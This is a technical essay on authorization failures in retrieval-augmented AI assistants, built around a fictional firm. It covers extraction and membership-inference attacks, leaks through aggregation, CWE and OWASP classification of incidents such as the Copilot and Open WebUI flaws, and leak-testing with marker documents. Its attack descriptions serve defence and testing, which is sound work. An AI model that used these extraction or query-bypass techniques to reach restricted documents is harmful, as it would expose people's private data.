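Switching to a better model may not stop leaks. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks on 14 models and found that models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, since the attacks work by giving instructions. Changes that made answers more faithful to the retrieved documents could also increase leakage. Results varied widely between models. On Enron's emails, one attack extracted 88.3 percent of the maximum obtainable in 200 queries from a system using Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8 percent from one using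 DeepSeek-V3. An output filter may therefore work less well after a firm changes its model.

### Working out whether a document is in the collection

Membership inference means working out from an assistant's answers whether a particular document is in its collection. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the text. If a clinic's assistant uses only the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record is in the collection reveals their diagnosis. In Mara's firm, someone with a leaked draft of the redundancy plan might use membership inference to check whether it is genuine.

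Xu and colleagues describe several ways an attacker can check whether the assistant has a suspected document, including comparing its answers with the document and asking questions it can answer only if it has that document. Mu and colleagues add that confidence scores in the response can reveal the document's presence.

A user might need only a few questions to infer whether the draft is in the collection. Suppose the assistant answers each question correctly with a probability of 90 percent if the draft is there and 20 percent if it isn't. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the draft is there by 4.5. Five independent correct answers multiply them by 4.5⁵ ≈ 1,845, which raises an initial probability of 1 percent to about 95 percent. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports in its title that five queries suffice for an attack based on entailment (whether one text follows from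 another).

*E-MIA* (2026) points out that an attacker may learn either that a document is in the collection or that the system can retrieve it. If the system checks permissions for each document before the search, and leaks nothing through counts or citations, Mara's answers depend only on documents she may read. She can then use membership inference to test for those documents, but not for the plan or any other forbidden file.

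Access control can't help when everyone may query the whole collection, as with a public medical assistant. One defence in that case is to add calibrated randomness when building the collection. In a 2026 study by Abouelenein and Torki that Liu and colleagues cite, this reduced the accuracy of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given document is in the collection, from 70.22 to 53.60 percent. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate if half of the tested documents were in the collection. The system's accuracy on its ordinary task fell by 2.6 percent.

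### Permitted fragments that add up to a secret

Mara may be able to learn about the redundancies without any forbidden document. The budget guidelines show that staff costs for her team will fall from £400,000 to £250,000. A page on pay gives the average cost of a post as £50,000. Dividing the difference by the cost per post gives

(400,000 − 250,000) / 50,000 = 3

A desk plan for April confirms it by showing five desks for her team of eight. This is aggregation, in which permitted fragments combine into a restricted conclusion. Neither a permission filter nor the stricter condition on the whole reply can stop it, because every chunk belongs to *R*(Mara).

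When Mara asks about her budget, the assistant can find the three documents, work out how they fit together and do the calculation. Some would say this discloses nothing because she could have done it all by hand, but she would first have had to suspect something.

Xu and colleagues sort attacks on private knowledge into membership inference, extraction of chosen records, and extraction of as much unknown content as possible over many queries. The last type differs slightly from Mara's case because the attacker collects pieces of the protected content itself, whereas Mara has permission to read all three documents.

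The firm can't review every combination of documents, since Mara's 50 alone form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A more practical approach is to start from the few conclusions that must stay secret and check which open documents point to them. For the redundancy plan, the head of personnel could ask Finance to publish staff costs only for the whole department until the announcement. That would hide the cut to Mara's team among other changes, but managers would have to wait for figures they need. The firm could simply publish the desk plan later.

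## Classifying a disclosure as an authorization failure

If Mara learns about the redundancy plan from the assistant, the firm must know the cause before it can decide who should repair the fault, how urgent it is and whether to tell a regulator. Security teams classify causes with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software and hardware flaws that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 came out on 28 October and contains 956 weaknesses. Eight of them cover most of the ways an assistant can disclose a restricted document.

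### Four questions

Permissions change, so the reviewer starts by saving the search log and the document's permission history. The reviewer then asks four questions about the moment when the assistant replied:

1. Did the recorded permissions deny Mara the document? If they allowed it, this is oversharing. The reviewer can stop here unless another rule, such as a confidentiality label, should have kept the document out of the answer.
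2. Did she receive the document's text, details such as its title, or only a sign that it exists?
3. Whose identity did the search use?
4. Was the permission check missing, wrong, late or stale?

The reviewer answers the first question using the access list in the file store, not the copy in the index. If the file store denied Mara access to the plan but the index allowed it, the disclosure is an authorization bypass, even though the search followed the index's copy. In a shared channel, the reviewer has to ask the question for everyone who could read the assistant's reply.

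The third question also determines which of the assistant's answers the reviewer must check. If one chunk lost its access list, the reviewer checks the answers that used that chunk. If every search ran under an account that can read all 1,000 documents, the reviewer has to check every answer the assistant has given.

| What the reviewer finds | CWE entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No program checked permission | 862, missing authorization | A programmer left the filter out of a second search function |
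| A program checked permission incorrectly | 863, incorrect authorization | The filter combined the plan's access list with its folder's |
| The system didn't check again after permissions changed | 638, not using complete mediation | Mara got a cached answer after losing access |
| Changing an identifier opened someone else's data | 639, bypass through a user-controlled key | Mara put the plan's file number in her request |
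| People could search text whose originals they can't open | 612, improper authorization of an index | Mara's question retrieved a passage from the plan |
| The assistant forwarded a request under its own identity | 441, confused deputy | The file store saw the assistant's account and returned the plan |
| The text was protected, but details derived from it weren't | 1230, exposure through metadata | The source list showed the plan's title |
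| Different replies revealed that a document exists | 203, observable discrepancy | A link returned "forbidden" instead of "not found" |

Several rows can apply to one fault. If a missing filter shows Mara both the plan's text and its title, the firm has one fault to repair, and the reviewer should record its cause before listing the effects.

### Missing, wrong, late and stale checks

MITRE's *CWE-862* covers products that perform no authorization check, and *CWE-863* covers products that perform one incorrectly. In one *CWE-862* example, a bulletin board requires users to log in but then shows them any private message whose identifier they supply.

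MITRE marks missing authorization as "often prevalent" in AI products. It also notes that authorization weaknesses may arise when developers adapt a single-user application for many users. This can easily happen with an assistant if a programmer builds a prototype to search their own files and the firm later opens it to 200 people. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports that missing authorization rose five places to fourth in that year's ranking, which covers all kinds of software.

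Late checks are harder to classify. Under CWE-863, MITRE has a narrower entry for authorization that runs too early, before the program has worked out which file a path refers to, but none for authorization that runs too late. If an output filter let a paraphrase of the plan through, CWE-863 is the best fit, because a check took place and failed. If the forbidden text reached the model but did not affect the answer, nobody has learned anything from it yet, but the weakness remains and the reviewer should record it.

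Stale permissions may fall under MITRE's *CWE-638*, which covers products that don't check access every time, so people may keep access after it is revoked. A cached answer that skips the permission check is a clear example. A nightly copy of the access lists is less clear, because the search does check Mara's access every time, but against yesterday's list. MITRE's remedy for CWE-638, invalidating cached privileges whenever permissions change, would also work for the nightly copy, so CWE-638 is a reasonable choice, although a reviewer could also defend CWE-863.

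### Keys and deputies

MITRE's *CWE-639* describes users who reach other people's data by changing the key that identifies it, such as a file number in a web request. MITRE notes that this can cause horizontal escalation, or vertical escalation if the key is a flag that marks administrators. A search function that takes the user's name from the browser also fits this description.

MITRE classifies CWE-639 as a type of incorrect authorization, but its own example has no authorization check. The program lists only the user's own invoices but displays any invoice whose number the user sends. The difference between a missing check and an incorrect one is therefore less clear in practice than in MITRE's classification, and it isn't worth a long argument among reviewers.

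The confused deputy has a stricter definition in MITRE's *CWE-441* than in everyday use. A program forwards a request to an outside system without preserving who made it, so the request appears to come from the program. MITRE treats this as a vulnerability only under three conditions:

- The program has different access from the requester. The assistant's account can read 1,000 documents and Mara can read 50.
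- The requester can't make the request directly. The file store would refuse to open the plan for her.
- The requester can create a request that the program doesn't intend to forward for them. This is doubtful, because the assistant is supposed to search for answers to budget questions.

If the assistant queries the firm's file store under its own account, CWE-441 is still useful because MITRE's remedy is right for this case: the assistant should forward the original requester's identity all the way to the target. If the assistant searches its own index, no outside system is involved, and CWE-862 or CWE-612 fits better. MITRE also acknowledges that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker could be described as confused deputies, so a reviewer who applies CWE-441 too freely will learn little from it.

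### Why an entry for search engines fits so well

MITRE's *CWE-612* was submitted in 2007, long before retrieval-augmented assistants. It describes a product that creates a search index of private documents but doesn't restrict the index to people allowed to see the originals. Its test is nearly the condition *K* ⊆ *R*, since both compare what a search gives a person with what that person may read at the source. It also separates bypass from oversharing. If a company-wide link lets Mara open the plan, she is authorized to see the original, and CWE-612 doesn't apply.

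MITRE explains that attackers could obtain parts of the documents through targeted searches, although Mara didn't need one. The danger is greater, according to MITRE, if the results include text around the search terms. Retrieval-augmented assistants return this surrounding text by design. For example, a search for "budget" returns an 800-token chunk, and the model then explains it.

The entry is also specific enough for MITRE's own rules. MITRE prefers reviewers to use "base" entries, which are detailed enough to suggest a particular remedy. Both 862 and 863 are broader "class" entries, and MITRE tells reviewers to look for a better fit among the narrower entries below them. But 612 isn't below either of them:

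```
285  Improper authorization
     862   Missing authorization
           638   Not using complete mediation
     863   Incorrect authorization
           639   Bypass through a user-controlled key
     1230  Exposure through metadata
           612   Improper authorization of an index
200  Exposure of sensitive information
     203   Observable discrepancy
```

A reviewer who follows the advice and searches below 862 or 863 will therefore miss 612. This may be one reason so few people use it. In one public vulnerability database, GCVE's *CWE-612* lists 21 vulnerabilities, while GCVE's *CWE-863* lists 6,268. The most recent of the 21 concerns an app that wrote users' credentials to a log, which has little to do with a search index. MITRE calls the weakness "probably under-studied and under-reported". Counting records under 612 would therefore badly underestimate how often search indexes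 leak.

The entry above it, MITRE's *CWE-1230*, covers products that block direct access to a resource but don't sufficiently limit access to metadata derived from it. MITRE counts search indexes and statistical reports as metadata. That is an odd label for an index that stores complete passages, but it fits a source list that shows the title of a document whose text the filter removed.

The reviewer needs MITRE's *CWE-203* to classify leaks that reveal whether a document exists. Its examples include a version control system whose error messages differed depending on whether a file existed, and a virtual machine whose delays revealed that files existed. MITRE classifies CWE-203 as information exposure, so a firm that counts only authorization weaknesses will miss these leaks.

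### OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS

Many firms report AI risks using lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications ranks broad risks, so it is less specific than CWE about what a programmer should fix.

In the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, LLM08 covered vector and embedding weaknesses. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* summarizes two of the risks in that entry. Retrieved information may reach unauthorized users, and a system may confuse the contexts of different users within a tenant. The 2026 edition renumbers the entry as LLM09 without changing its scope, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. LLM08 now refers to hidden context exposure, which grew out of an entry on leaked system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and covers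 any hidden operational context. A report that cites LLM08 without the year is therefore ambiguous.

Mara's case could fall under several entries. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts sensitive information disclosure second in the 2026 list. That entry describes what happened to the firm, while LLM09 describes the part of the system that failed. LLM08 arguably applies too, because the retrieved chunks were in the context, where Mara couldn't see them. But LLM09 is closer to the cause, because seeing those chunks would do no harm if she had permission to read them.

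For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its community vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Using incident data is better than relying on a vote alone, but the databases record flaws in products. If a firm's own sharing link exposes its redundancy plan, there is usually no product flaw to record. The incident data therefore probably miss most oversharing, and the fall from eighth to ninth place is poor evidence that document assistants have become safer.

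OWASP's separate list for agentic applications has an entry on identity and privilege abuse, which fits an assistant that uses its builder's login to answer everyone. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. These can describe an outsider who plants instructions in an email, but they hardly apply to Mara's case, because she only asked about her budget.

### The overshared plan and the confidential emails

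If the plan has a company-wide link, the answer to the first question is enough to classify the disclosure as oversharing, and none of the eight entries applies to the assistant.

The fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 is harder to classify. Firms can set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that restricts what software may do with sensitive content, to stop Copilot from processing anything labelled confidential. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* gives an example of how this should work. An administrator sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

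During the fault, Copilot summarized emails despite their confidential labels. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that Microsoft told administrators in notice CW1226324 that these messages were "being incorrectly processed". Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar, in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, presumes that Copilot could also read incoming messages quoted in sent mail and drafts.

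Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) counts the month from 21 January to 18 February, when Microsoft confirmed the problem. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, so it may have begun earlier. The administrator who tested the rule had been affected without noticing.

Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorized to see. Intelligibberish objects that this misses the reason organisations use labels. Both can be right, because they concern different permissions. An employee may read their own sent mail, but the firm had forbidden Copilot to process it. The firm might have done so because it had promised a client that no AI system would handle the client's documents, or because it worried that someone would paste an unlabelled summary into a less protected file.

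Under CWE, whether the disclosure was an authorization failure depends on whether the "actor" whose access the product should check is the employee or Copilot. If it is the employee, there was no authorization failure. If it is Copilot, the failure is CWE-863 (Incorrect Authorization), because the policy denied access and the product didn't enforce the denial correctly. The CWE-863 classification is more useful because it records that a control failed. The reviewer should add that no new person is known to have gained access, since "authorization failure" alone would lead readers to think that strangers had read the emails.

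### A missing check in Open WebUI

CVE-2026-44560, a flaw in Open WebUI, is a much clearer bypass. A user could name a file or knowledge base in a chat request, and the software would search it for material to answer from. GitLab lists five routes this search could take. The software checked the user's access when it loaded a whole file into the context, but not when it searched the file's chunks, which was the default. It also checked access on the main route to a knowledge base, but a user could bypass that check by describing the knowledge base as text.

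According to GitHub's *GHSA-h36f-rqpx-j5wx* (2026), an attacker needed an Open WebUI account and a file's identifier to extract the file's content. Anyone who once had access to a file may still have its identifier, and GitHub warns that former readers could continue extracting content indefinitely.

Three CWE entries describe parts of this flaw. The authorization check was missing (CWE-862), the user supplied the key (CWE-639), and the index was open to people barred from the original documents (CWE-612). MITRE prefers specific entries, so CWE-612 should come first because it identifies exactly what needs protection. Adding CWE-862 helps people who search for missing checks. Databases often list only the broad entry, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70487* does for a similar flaw that Open WebUI fixed in version 0.11.0.

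Open WebUI added checks for the first flaw, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-54019* (2026) reports that users could bypass them when several tenants shared a Milvus vector database. The new check let unknown collection names through, on the assumption that they were old or temporary. The software then inserted the name into a database query without escaping it, so a user could submit a name that changed the query to match other people's files. The first flaw was therefore a missing check, while the second was an incorrect check that failed open and also allowed an injection attack.

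### Who is responsible for oversharing

Microsoft holds that Copilot gives users no new access, so an overshared plan is the customer's mistake. The weakness list supports this position on the assistant, because Mara had permission to read the plan. The position is also practical, because no vendor can tell from an access list what the document's owner intended.

The argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it could foresee the harm. Connecting an assistant can turn a forgotten sharing link from a small risk into a likely disclosure, and the vendor knows this better than a customer installing its first assistant. The vendor also chooses the default settings. Microsoft advises administrators to tighten SharePoint's sharing options, so it can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

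Safer defaults would make staff request access more often, and they wouldn't correct links that people created years ago. But they would prevent some new mistakes for every customer at once, including small firms with nobody to read the guidance.

A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask whether a customer who kept the default settings would have had the same problem. The firm is mainly responsible if the head of personnel chose a company-wide link when the default was to share with named people, but the vendor shares the blame if the company-wide link was the default. A reviewer could classify the second case under CWE-1188, which covers insecure defaults that administrators are expected to change, though the entry would apply to the file store's sharing menu, not to the assistant. A vendor that sells both the assistant and the file store has more responsibility than one whose assistant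 only reads another company's file store.

### What the class means for repairs, severity and reporting

The class of failure determines who must fix it. The document's owner corrects an access list that includes too many people, while the firm's programmers repair a missing filter in software they wrote. The Open WebUI project publishes a new version to fix a flaw in its software, but the flaw remains at every firm that hasn't installed it. Microsoft repaired the Copilot fault in its own service, and customers had to rely on its notices to learn whether they had been affected.

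Vulnerability databases usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the score for a flaw that exposes data within one system, without altering it or interrupting service, is

score = 6.42*C* + 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

rounded up to one decimal place. *C* is the loss of confidentiality (0.56 for high, 0.22 for low). The other letters measure how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a victim has to do something. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2729* (2026) rates the first Open WebUI flaw as a simple network attack by someone with an ordinary account, without any action by the victim:

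6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 6.43

This rounds up to 6.5, or "medium". Lutra Security gives the later flaw only 5.3. Both flaws let a logged-in user who knows a file's identifier read its content, but Lutra rates the second attack as highly complex, which lowers *AC* from 0.77 to 0.44. A firm shouldn't read much into a difference of this size.

A flaw can score higher if it also lets attackers change data. Corgea's *CVE-2026-45402* gives a score of 8.1 to an Open WebUI flaw that let users attach other people's files to their own folders by supplying an unchecked identifier. This flaw fits CWE-639. If Mara saw only the plan's title, the loss of confidentiality would be low and the formula would give 4.3.

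These scores don't reflect what the documents contain. A missing filter gets 6.5 whether the library holds redundancy plans or canteen menus. CVSS gives zero to a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the Copilot fault could score zero if nobody gained new access, even for a firm that had broken a promise to a client. Oversharing gets no score unless a product has a flaw. The firm therefore needs its own measure of urgency, such as the score it used to rank documents in its library review.

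The failure's class also does not determine whether the firm has to report a breach. UK data protection law covers security breaches, including accidental ones, that lead to the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected.

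This definition doesn't depend on access lists or CWE numbers. If the redundancy plan names the three people who will lose their jobs, the firm may have to report Mara's discovery even though the access list allowed her to read the plan. If the plan contains only costs and identifies nobody, its disclosure might not involve personal data, however damaging it is. With a software flaw, the firm also has to find out whether anyone used it, because running a vulnerable version of Open WebUI doesn't prove that a disclosure took place. The firm can only check if it recorded who asked each question and which files each answer drew on.

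## Testing whether restricted content can reach a user

To look for these failures before users encounter them, a tester asks the assistant questions from several accounts and checks what it retrieves for each. The test requires documents that would do no harm if leaked and a list of what each account should be able to read.

### Test accounts and marker documents

The tester needs accounts that should get different results. In the fictional firm, these could belong to Mara, her peer Ben, the head of personnel, and a buyer at a client company that uses the same assistant, as a separate tenant, to look up its orders. A new test account in the "Analysts" group can't fully replace Mara's because it lacks the personal grants and old memberships that real accounts collect, so it is better to copy the permissions of a few real employees. An account in more than 200 groups is also worth including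 because Microsoft's login tokens omit the group list above that number.

The tester then plants marker documents, which are invented files with known permissions. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses such files to test whether AI providers train on users' documents. The auditor adds a marker to an otherwise realistic document, writes questions that match the document, and checks that the search retrieved it.

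Mara's firm could store the marker document beside the redundancy plan, with the same access list. The document could describe furniture costs for an invented office called Heron House. It shouldn't mention redundancies, because a fake redundancy plan would alarm people as much as a real one if it leaked. It would contain a random code, such as 7f3a91c204be6d58, and an invented fact, such as a price of £41,370 for chairs. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses both kinds of marker. Its code is 64 random digits, and one of its false facts is "The sun rises in the west".

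A program can find the code reliably, but a model may leave it out of an answer because it has no meaning. The price is more likely to remain when the model paraphrases the document. The title and each chunk should have their own codes, so that the tester can tell if a single chunk has lost its access list.

### The procedure

1. Ask a question that the marker document answers, using the head of personnel's account. If the marker doesn't appear, a clean result for Mara may only mean that the search can't find it.
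2. Ask from the other accounts. Include ordinary questions ("What will office furniture cost next year?") and pointed ones ("List the prices for Heron House").
3. Continue some conversations with questions based on the previous answer, because three questions can reveal what one doesn't.
4. For each question, save the candidate set, context, answer, citations and logs separately.
5. Remove an account's access, delete a marker document and move an account to another group. After each change, repeat the questions until the result changes, and record how long that takes. Ask in old conversations as well as new ones, and after a permitted reader has asked the same question, in case the assistant stored the answer.

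Recording the candidate set, context, answer and citations separately shows where a fault lies. If the marker is in the candidate set but not the context, a post-filter has worked. If it reaches the context but not the answer, the permission check has failed, even though the user never saw the marker. Sibo Liu notes that scoring answers can't detect this failure, because a model can give an acceptable answer with a forbidden fact in its context. A marker that appears only in the citations suggests the application built the citations from unfiltered results. A marker that appears in the answer but not the context probably came from a cache.

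A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a leak test should ask each question more than once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests. A single answer differed from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5 percent of prompts, and the majority of three answers differed on about 5 percent. A leak test should record a leak if any answer reveals restricted content, even if most do not.

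### Expected and observed results

The table gives invented results for one question per cell. The first word in each cell shows whether the document should reach the context, and the second shows whether it did.

| Account | Budget guidelines | Contract shared with Mara by name | Marker beside the redundancy plan | Client's order list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, analyst | Yes / yes | Yes / no | No / no | No / no |
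| Ben, analyst | Yes / yes | No / no | No / yes | No / no |
| Head of personnel | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes | No / no |
| Client's buyer, other tenant | No / no | No / no | No / no | Yes / yes |

Two cells are wrong. Mara didn't get her contract because a department filter excluded it. Ben had access to the marker document until that morning, and the index still held the old access list. The model didn't use the marker in its answer, so he noticed nothing.

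The expected results must come from the file store, because Ben's result would look correct against the index's copy.

### Three measures

The tester summarizes the results as three rates. A test is forbidden if the user asks about a document they are not allowed to read, and permitted if they are allowed to read it.

- Unauthorized-context rate = (forbidden tests that put at least one unauthorized chunk in the context) / (forbidden tests)
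- Unauthorized-answer rate = (forbidden tests whose reply reveals restricted content, including in citations) / (forbidden tests)
- Wrongful denial rate = (permitted tests where the document doesn't reach the context) / (permitted tests)

In the table, the unauthorized-context rate is 1 in 10, the unauthorized-answer rate is 0 in 10 and the wrongful denial rate is 1 in 6. Permitted questions can also bring in forbidden chunks, so the tester should check their contexts too and report any leaks separately. The unauthorized-context rate records only whether a leak occurred, so a count such as Thornton's Leakage@k is a useful addition.

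An assistant that never returns anything scores zero on the first two rates, because an empty context contains no forbidden chunk, but its wrongful denial rate is 100 percent. Arceo and Narsing's post-filter came close to this with their largest store. Their permission rules had been correct in all 48 cases of a separate test, so correct rules don't guarantee useful results.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials, delays and the burden on users along with prevented attacks. An average rate of false denials can hide denials that affect only some staff. In the tests by Siu and colleagues, models most often left both the permitted and the forbidden request undone when the subject was personnel, finance or clients. A firm should therefore measure false denials separately for the staff who work with its most sensitive files.

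The leak rate also depends on which calls are counted. Arceo and Narsing report one rate for probes that seek another tenant's documents and a second for all calls to the system. If 30 of 300 probes leaked documents and none of 300 permitted questions did, the first rate would be 10 percent and the second 5 percent.

The unauthorized-answer rate is the hardest to measure. When Liu and colleagues compared an automatic search for exact answers with human judgement, the search caught only 51.8 percent of the responses in which people found recovered content. The unauthorized-context rate doesn't have this problem because a program can compare each chunk's identifier with the access list.

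### What a clean result proves

If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean tests, the leak rate could still be as high as 1 percent. With 1,000, it could be up to 0.3 percent. In an organisation that asks 10,000 questions a day, that would mean up to 30 leaks a day. To lower the bound to one leak a day, the organisation would need about 30,000 clean tests.

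These are upper limits, not estimates, and they apply only to questions like the ones tested. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test that finds no failures places no limit on failures in real use unless its questions represent real use. Probes aimed at forbidden documents probably cause leaks more often than everyday questions do, so the everyday rate may be lower. But it could be higher if staff use a feature that nobody tested.

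The tests must also be independent. Kaur corrects for groups of similar questions by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. Suppose the tester writes 25 versions of each of 12 questions, for a total of 300. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 88 independent tests, and the bound rises from 1 to 3.4 percent.

For permission faults, the correlation may be much higher. A permission check depends on the user and the document, so 300 wordings of Mara's question about one plan mostly test the same decision. Testing more users, documents and features is more informative than rewording questions.

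When attackers adapt their questions, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred questions, because each question depends on the earlier replies. After three failed campaigns, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent.

A few tests can still rule out a large fault. Without a permission check, at least 98 percent of Arceo and Narsing's probes leaked restricted content. If a similar probe returns none, the odds that a check is in place rise about fiftyfold. A fault that affects one question in 500 is much harder to find, and 300 tests would miss it 55 percent of the time.

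Tests of the context are also fast because they don't use the language model. In one of Arceo and Narsing's setups, a filtered search took about 0.3 seconds, so 30,000 searches would take about two and a half hours. The tester could run them overnight and test complete answers, which takes longer, on a smaller sample.

### When the design proves more than the tests

Examining the program's design can rule out disclosure even for questions nobody has tested. If all text must pass through one function before it reaches the model, and that function drops every chunk the user isn't authorized to read, no question can bring a restricted chunk to the model, however it is worded.

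Sibo Liu proves a result of this kind for an agent's memory. The proof assumes correct identities, correct records of who may read each item, correct checking code and a check on every path to the model. If these conditions hold, no forbidden item reaches the model in any history. In the experiments, Liu's two designs put no forbidden item into 200,000 contexts drawn from 10,000 simulated histories. Cautiously counting each history only once gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the failure rate.

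Testers can therefore concentrate on the conditions. Arceo and Narsing state that the login service must match each user to the right tenant, nobody may change a document's ownership label after it enters the index, and the database must apply filters correctly. A tester can try to break each of these conditions directly, for example by editing a label from an ordinary account.

The firm can even check every label instead of a sample. With 200 employees and 12,000 chunks, it would compare 2.4 million permission decisions with the file store's. This would take 40 minutes at one millisecond per decision, which is roughly the most time Arceo and Narsing's policy check took.

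A structural argument fails if content can reach the user without passing through the check. In Thornton's tests, an argument that covered only the filtered vector search would have been correct about that search but missed the leak through the graph. The argument also fails if the check uses the wrong user or an outdated access list.

A guard's rule sometimes covers less than the claim made about it. Liu and colleagues' guard blocks eight-token matches, but it can miss longer copies when an attacker requests the text in pieces. In one test on Phi-4-14B, with the requests spread over four turns, the guard let a 20-token copy through in 4 of the 52 cases where the attack had worked without it. A version that checked the whole session stopped all of them.

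### Reading published zero-leak results

Liu and colleagues' October 2026 survey audited 118 papers that propose or test protections for retrieval-augmented systems. Two annotators coded each paper.

| What the survey found | Papers out of 118 |
|---|---|
| The main measure is whether the system withholds restricted documents or answers | 26 |
| The attacker is an authorized user | 16 |
| The attacker can ask repeated questions and adapt them to the replies | 11 |
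| High concern about how the paper reports uncertainty | 72 |
| The protection improved results | 108 |

A firm can't use most of these papers to determine whether Mara could reach the redundancy plan. The other 92 mainly measure something else, such as resistance to planted documents or the ability to prove that someone copied a collection. The papers also study outsiders or people who add malicious files more often than users with legitimate accounts, like Mara. If the first three features in the table were unrelated, we would expect about 0.3 papers to have all three.

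The 108 reported improvements are weak evidence that protections usually work, because researchers seldom publish defences that failed, and in 51 of the papers the attacker could ask only one question. However, high success rates are plausible for access checks that apply a fixed rule.

Concern about uncertainty is usually high because a paper gives a single figure with no interval or statistical test. Even an interval can mislead when the result is zero. In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues report zero copying across 40 documents, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.0 percent. They calculated the interval by resampling the results, and resampling 40 zeros can only produce zeros. The exact upper bound is about 7 percent.

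A published result of zero leaks is most persuasive when the same attack succeeds without the protection, the system still returns useful documents, and the design explains the result. Arceo and Narsing's study meets the first and third conditions well. Its 300 probes without a leak are, on their own, consistent with a leak rate of up to 1 percent. The result still shows that the design can work, but a firm has to test its own version.

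### The minimum evidence

Before launch, a reviewer should ask for:

- a list of every path by which text can reach the model or the user, with the location of each permission check
- the full matrix of accounts and documents, with the saved records behind it
- proof that permitted readers can retrieve the markers, and that the markers leak in a test copy with the check switched off
- the three rates as counts, with upper bounds and the number of distinct user and document pairs
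- the longest delay measured after a revocation, a deletion and a group change

The counts behind a leakage rate matter because "0 percent leakage" could mean no leaks in 20 tests or none in 20,000. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures about leading AI models and found only one yes-or-no harm result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests. The reviewer should also treat any leak as a fault to explain before launch, however low the overall rate.

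After a change, the firm can repeat the tests that the change might affect:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New document source | Permission copying, revocation and deletion for that source |
| New chunk size or embedding model | Labels on every chunk, and wrongful denials |
| New search step, tool or cache | The full matrix through the new path |
| New login system or group structure | Identity and group tests for every type of account |
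| New language model | Answer tests, plus the full matrix if the model chooses its own searches |

The matrix is also small enough to run every night. Its 16 cells, with three questions per cell and three answers per question, require 144 answers. Generating them takes between 7 and 17 minutes at three to seven seconds each.

The firm can also leave the markers in the live library and raise an alarm if one enters the context for a user who isn't authorized to read it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a related method that adds unusual strings to retrieved chunks and treats their appearance in the output as a sign of extraction. The firm's alarm has to check who asked, because the head of personnel is allowed to retrieve the marker. The document should also state that it is a test, so that nobody copies its £41,370 figure for chairs into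 a real budget.
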